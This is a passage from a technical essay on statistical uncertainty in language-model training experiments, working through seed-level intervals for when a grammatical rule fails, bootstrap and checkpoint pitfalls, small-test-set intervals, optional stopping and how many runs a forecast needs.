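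The sign test ignores how large the differences are. When Li and Sreedhar changed half the cases of "an" to "a", the accuracy of the three seeds fell by 0.19, 0.29 and 0.41. The average drop is 0.30, with a t interval of ±0.27 that just excludes zero (p = 0.04). This stronger result depends on assuming that such drops are normally distributed. A reader who doesn't accept that assumption has only the sign test's p-value of 0.25.

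The order of the results across doses is also evidence. In the pronoun experiment, the average margin fell in the predicted order across the unedited corpus and three doses. Four items can be ordered in 24 ways, so the probability of matching the predicted order by chance is 1/24, or 4%. Li and Sreedhar give this figure and say that the weight of the evidence depends on their having registered the prediction. For the six levels of the "an" experiment, the probability is 1/720.

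Both figures assume that every order was equally likely beforehand, which makes the result look stronger than it is. Almost anyone would have expected the unedited corpus to come first and the fully edited one last. That leaves only the order of the middle levels in doubt, and the chance of getting it right by luck is 1/2 for the pronoun rule and 1/24 for "an".

### An interval for the "an" threshold

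Li and Sreedhar gave no interval for the share of changed cases at which the "an" rule fails. The new calculation below uses the accuracies they published for each seed. Failure here means accuracy below 0.5.

| Share of "an" changed | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| 0.667 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
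| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For each seed, take the two neighbouring doses on either side of 0.5 accuracy and draw a straight line between them. The line crosses 0.5 at these shares:

- Seed 42: 0.667 + 0.083 × (0.66 − 0.50) / (0.66 − 0.28) = 0.70
- Seed 43: 0.5 + 0.167 × (0.69 − 0.50) / (0.69 − 0.37) = 0.60
- Seed 44: 0.5 + 0.167 × (0.55 − 0.50) / (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.58

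The average is 0.63 and the standard deviation is 0.064. Multiplying 0.064 by 2.48 gives a margin of 0.16, so the threshold is between 0.47 and 0.79.

This width matters for the theory that a rule survives as long as the evidence for it outweighs the evidence against it. In this corpus the two are equal when 48% of the cases are changed, which is just inside the interval. The normal formula would have given 0.63 ± 0.07, which excludes 48%. Three seeds therefore can't rule out a threshold at equal evidence, but they don't support it very well either, because the estimate corresponds to a ratio of evidence for the rule to evidence against it of about 0.55.

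Seed 44 also shows that a single crossing can be fragile. Its accuracy rises from 0.45 to 0.47 as the share of changed cases goes from 0.667 to 0.75. If it had reached 0.51 instead, the curve would have crossed 0.5 three times. The threshold for that seed would then have been 0.58 using the first crossing or 0.75 using the last, so a forecast has to specify which crossing counts.

The spacing of the doses adds an error that more seeds can't remove. Without assuming straight lines between doses, we know only that seed 42 crossed between 0.667 and 0.75 and the other two between 0.5 and 0.667. The average could be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.69, even for these three seeds. Changing the criterion makes a larger difference. Li and Sreedhar required an accuracy of 0.8 for survival, and with that threshold the same calculation gives 0.30 ± 0.25. That figure depends entirely on the straight-line assumption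 because no dose between 0 and 0.5 was tested.

The ±0.16 may be too pessimistic. Every cell in the table is a separate training run, and runs at different doses may not resemble each other just because they share a seed number. If they don't, grouping them into three columns is arbitrary. A single straight line fitted to all 12 runs at the four doses from 0.5 to 0.9 also crosses 0.5 accuracy at 0.63, with a 95% interval from 0.54 to 0.69. This interval is narrower because 12 runs give a better estimate of the scatter than three crossings do, and it excludes equal evidence. But it assumes that the true curve is straight over this range, that the scatter is equal at every dose, and that runs with the same seed are unrelated. The four doses were also chosen after seeing the data. Whether equal evidence is excluded depends on these assumptions, so the question remains open until someone trains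 more seeds.

### What resampling leaves out

Many papers use the bootstrap instead of formulas, but it measures only the variation that comes from whatever the researcher resampled. For each run, Li and Sreedhar resampled the test items within each sentence template, which shows how precisely those items measure that run. Méloux and colleagues resampled the inputs to test the stability of circuits in existing models. Neither procedure shows how a new training run would behave.

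Three seeds are too few to get a reliable 95% interval by resampling the seeds themselves. There are 27 equally likely ways to draw three values from three with replacement, and one of them picks the lowest value every time. Its probability is 3.7%, more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out on each side, so the interval runs from the lowest value to the highest. For the "an" threshold, that would be 0.58 to 0.70. Even with ten thousand resamples, this range includes the true median only 75% of the time, because there is a 1 in 8 chance that all three values lie above it and the same chance that they all lie below.

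Test materials can cause the same problem. In *Copying Before Suppression*, the prompts share sentence templates, so the researchers resample the templates first and then the items within them. They have only three or four templates per setting, and they also report an interval that ignores the templates rather than rely on either interval alone. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) uses smaller training sets that are subsets of its larger ones, so results at different sizes are related, and the researchers resample each series of sizes as a whole. They say that having only three series limits the precision of their intervals.

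Standard intervals can be much too narrow when the problems come from few sources. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested intervals against a known true score by repeatedly drawing 100 problems from a large set of school mathematics questions, in which each template produces many variants. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.65 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.24 when they came from ten. The standard interval was about 13.5 points wide in both cases, so the share of intervals containing the true score dropped from 99% to 51%. Resampling whole templates raised the 51% to 85%. For a set of programming tasks taken from a single software project, resampling projects gave intervals that never contained the true score, because there was only one project to resample.

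### Checkpoints are not extra runs

A hundred checkpoints from one training run provide less information than a hundred independent measurements, because a run that is ahead at step 2,000 is usually still ahead at step 2,100. If the deviation at each checkpoint has a correlation r with the one before, and correlations fade steadily with distance, n checkpoints are equivalent to roughly n(1 − r)/(1 + r) independent measurements. With r = 0.9, 100 checkpoints are equivalent to about five independent measurements, all of the same run.

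To handle this, Marosi and Antal either give each run its own baseline in the statistical model (a random intercept) or calculate standard errors that treat all checkpoints from one run as a group. When a study has only a few runs, the simplest solution is to reduce each run to a single number, such as the step at which it crosses the threshold, and calculate the t interval from those numbers. More checkpoints are still useful because they locate each crossing more precisely.

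### Small test sets and the normal formula

The number of test items can also be too small for standard formulas. If p is the share of correct answers and N is the number of items, the usual standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N). Li and Sreedhar's original test has 12 pronoun items, and a model could easily get them all right. Then p = 1, so the standard error is zero and the interval is 100% ± 0.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, studied this problem by simulating test results with a known true accuracy. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal formula for large samples. With 100 independent items, the formula's nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with 30, 10 and 3 items. The ordinary bootstrap also performed poorly.

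Two simple alternatives did well. The Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions, never has zero width. For 12 correct answers out of 12, it runs from 76% to 100%. A Bayesian calculation that starts with every accuracy equally likely gives 75% to 99.8%. With three out of three, the lower ends are 44% and 40%, so the choice of method begins to matter, but three results are not strong evidence under either method.

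Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions that come in groups. With little data, Miller's correction for groups didn't reach the stated coverage either, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups did. That model assumed the same kind of variation that had generated the data, which gave it an advantage. When they changed the true accuracies so that they no longer matched the Bayesian calculation's assumptions, it generally still did no worse than the normal formula. Miller's methods were designed for much larger tests. His example of a test that can detect a 3-point difference between two models needs 969 independent questions.

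### Stopping early and choosing the doses

Every calculation so far assumes that the researcher fixed the number of runs in advance. Li and Sreedhar count a behaviour as established if at least two of three seeds show it. If each run has a 30% chance of showing it by luck, the chance that at least two of three do is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or 22%. If the researcher keeps adding seeds until two have shown the behaviour, up to a maximum of six, the chance is 58%. This is why Li and Sreedhar forbade adding seeds after reading a verdict. They could add seeds to a condition only through a dated amendment before reading the new results.

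Stopping when the interval looks narrow enough is less obviously wrong but has the same effect. The standard deviation estimated from three runs is less than half its true value 22% of the time, because the runs happened to be close together. A researcher who stops in those cases and continues in the others will publish too many intervals that are too narrow.

It makes sense to run a pilot to find roughly where a behaviour changes and place the doses there, but a single pilot run can mislead. If seed 42 had been the pilot for the "an" experiment, its crossing at 0.70 might have suggested doses between 0.65 and 0.80. According to the interpolated curves, the other two seeds would already have been below 0.5 at the lowest of these doses, so the experiment would have missed their crossings.

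Leaving out such runs would bias the threshold upwards, since only seeds that cross late would remain. Marosi and Antal keep them as limits. A run that hasn't reached the required level by the end of its budget counts as "at least this much", and one that has reached it by the first measurement counts as "at most this much". The final experiment should also use new seeds. If the pilot seed stays in, the doses will have been fitted to one of the runs they are meant to test.

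Li and Sreedhar used their pronoun-rule results to predict the "an" threshold, expecting the two thresholds to lie within a factor of two of each other. But the "an" rule had already weakened at their lowest dose, so with their chosen criterion of 0.8, the crossing fell in the one wide gap between their doses.

### How many runs a forecast needs

To plan an experiment, a researcher needs an estimate of how much the threshold varies between seeds. The three crossings for "an" give a standard deviation, s, of 0.064. She can then increase the number of seeds, n, until t × s / √n falls below the margin she wants. The table also gives the number of seeds needed if the true standard deviation is twice as large.

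| Desired 95% interval for the average threshold | Seeds needed if s = 0.064 | Seeds needed if s = 0.128 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ±0.10 | 5 | 9 |
| ±0.05 | 9 | 28 |
| ±0.02 | 43 | about 160 |

The last column is a realistic precaution because an estimate from three runs is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true standard deviation anywhere from about half to six times its size. Results from earlier studies of similar models can help in estimating the spread, as Qiu found for test scores. Using a pilot with 15 separate questions, Qiu predicted that using ten templates instead of 100 would raise the standard deviation by a factor of 3.49, and the measured factor was 3.52. The prediction had to account for how the problems were drawn, since the simple design-effect formula gave only 2.77. On the programming tasks, ten earlier AI systems were enough to predict the spread for a typical new system,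 but individual systems differed considerably.

These numbers apply to an estimate of the average threshold. A forecast is about runs that don't exist yet, and those vary too. The margin for the average of k new seeds, based on n old ones, is

t × s × √(1/n + 1/k)

With the three existing seeds, the forecast for a single new seed is 0.63 ± 0.32, which covers most of the possible range. Nine existing seeds would reduce the margin to ±0.16, but even an unlimited number would leave it at ±0.13 because single runs vary that much. Narrowing it further requires averaging over several new runs. Nine existing and nine new seeds would give ±0.07, and reaching ±0.05 would require 16 of each.

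For the "an" rule, training 32 seeds at each of five doses would take 160 runs, or about 69 hours on one graphics processor at Li and Sreedhar's average of 0.43 hours per run. Some of the doses should be closer together around 0.63, because the present spacing alone can shift the average threshold by several hundredths. Before training the 16 new seeds, the researcher would publish the predicted average threshold and its margin, the accuracy that defines the threshold, and a rule for curves that cross that accuracy more than once or not at all.
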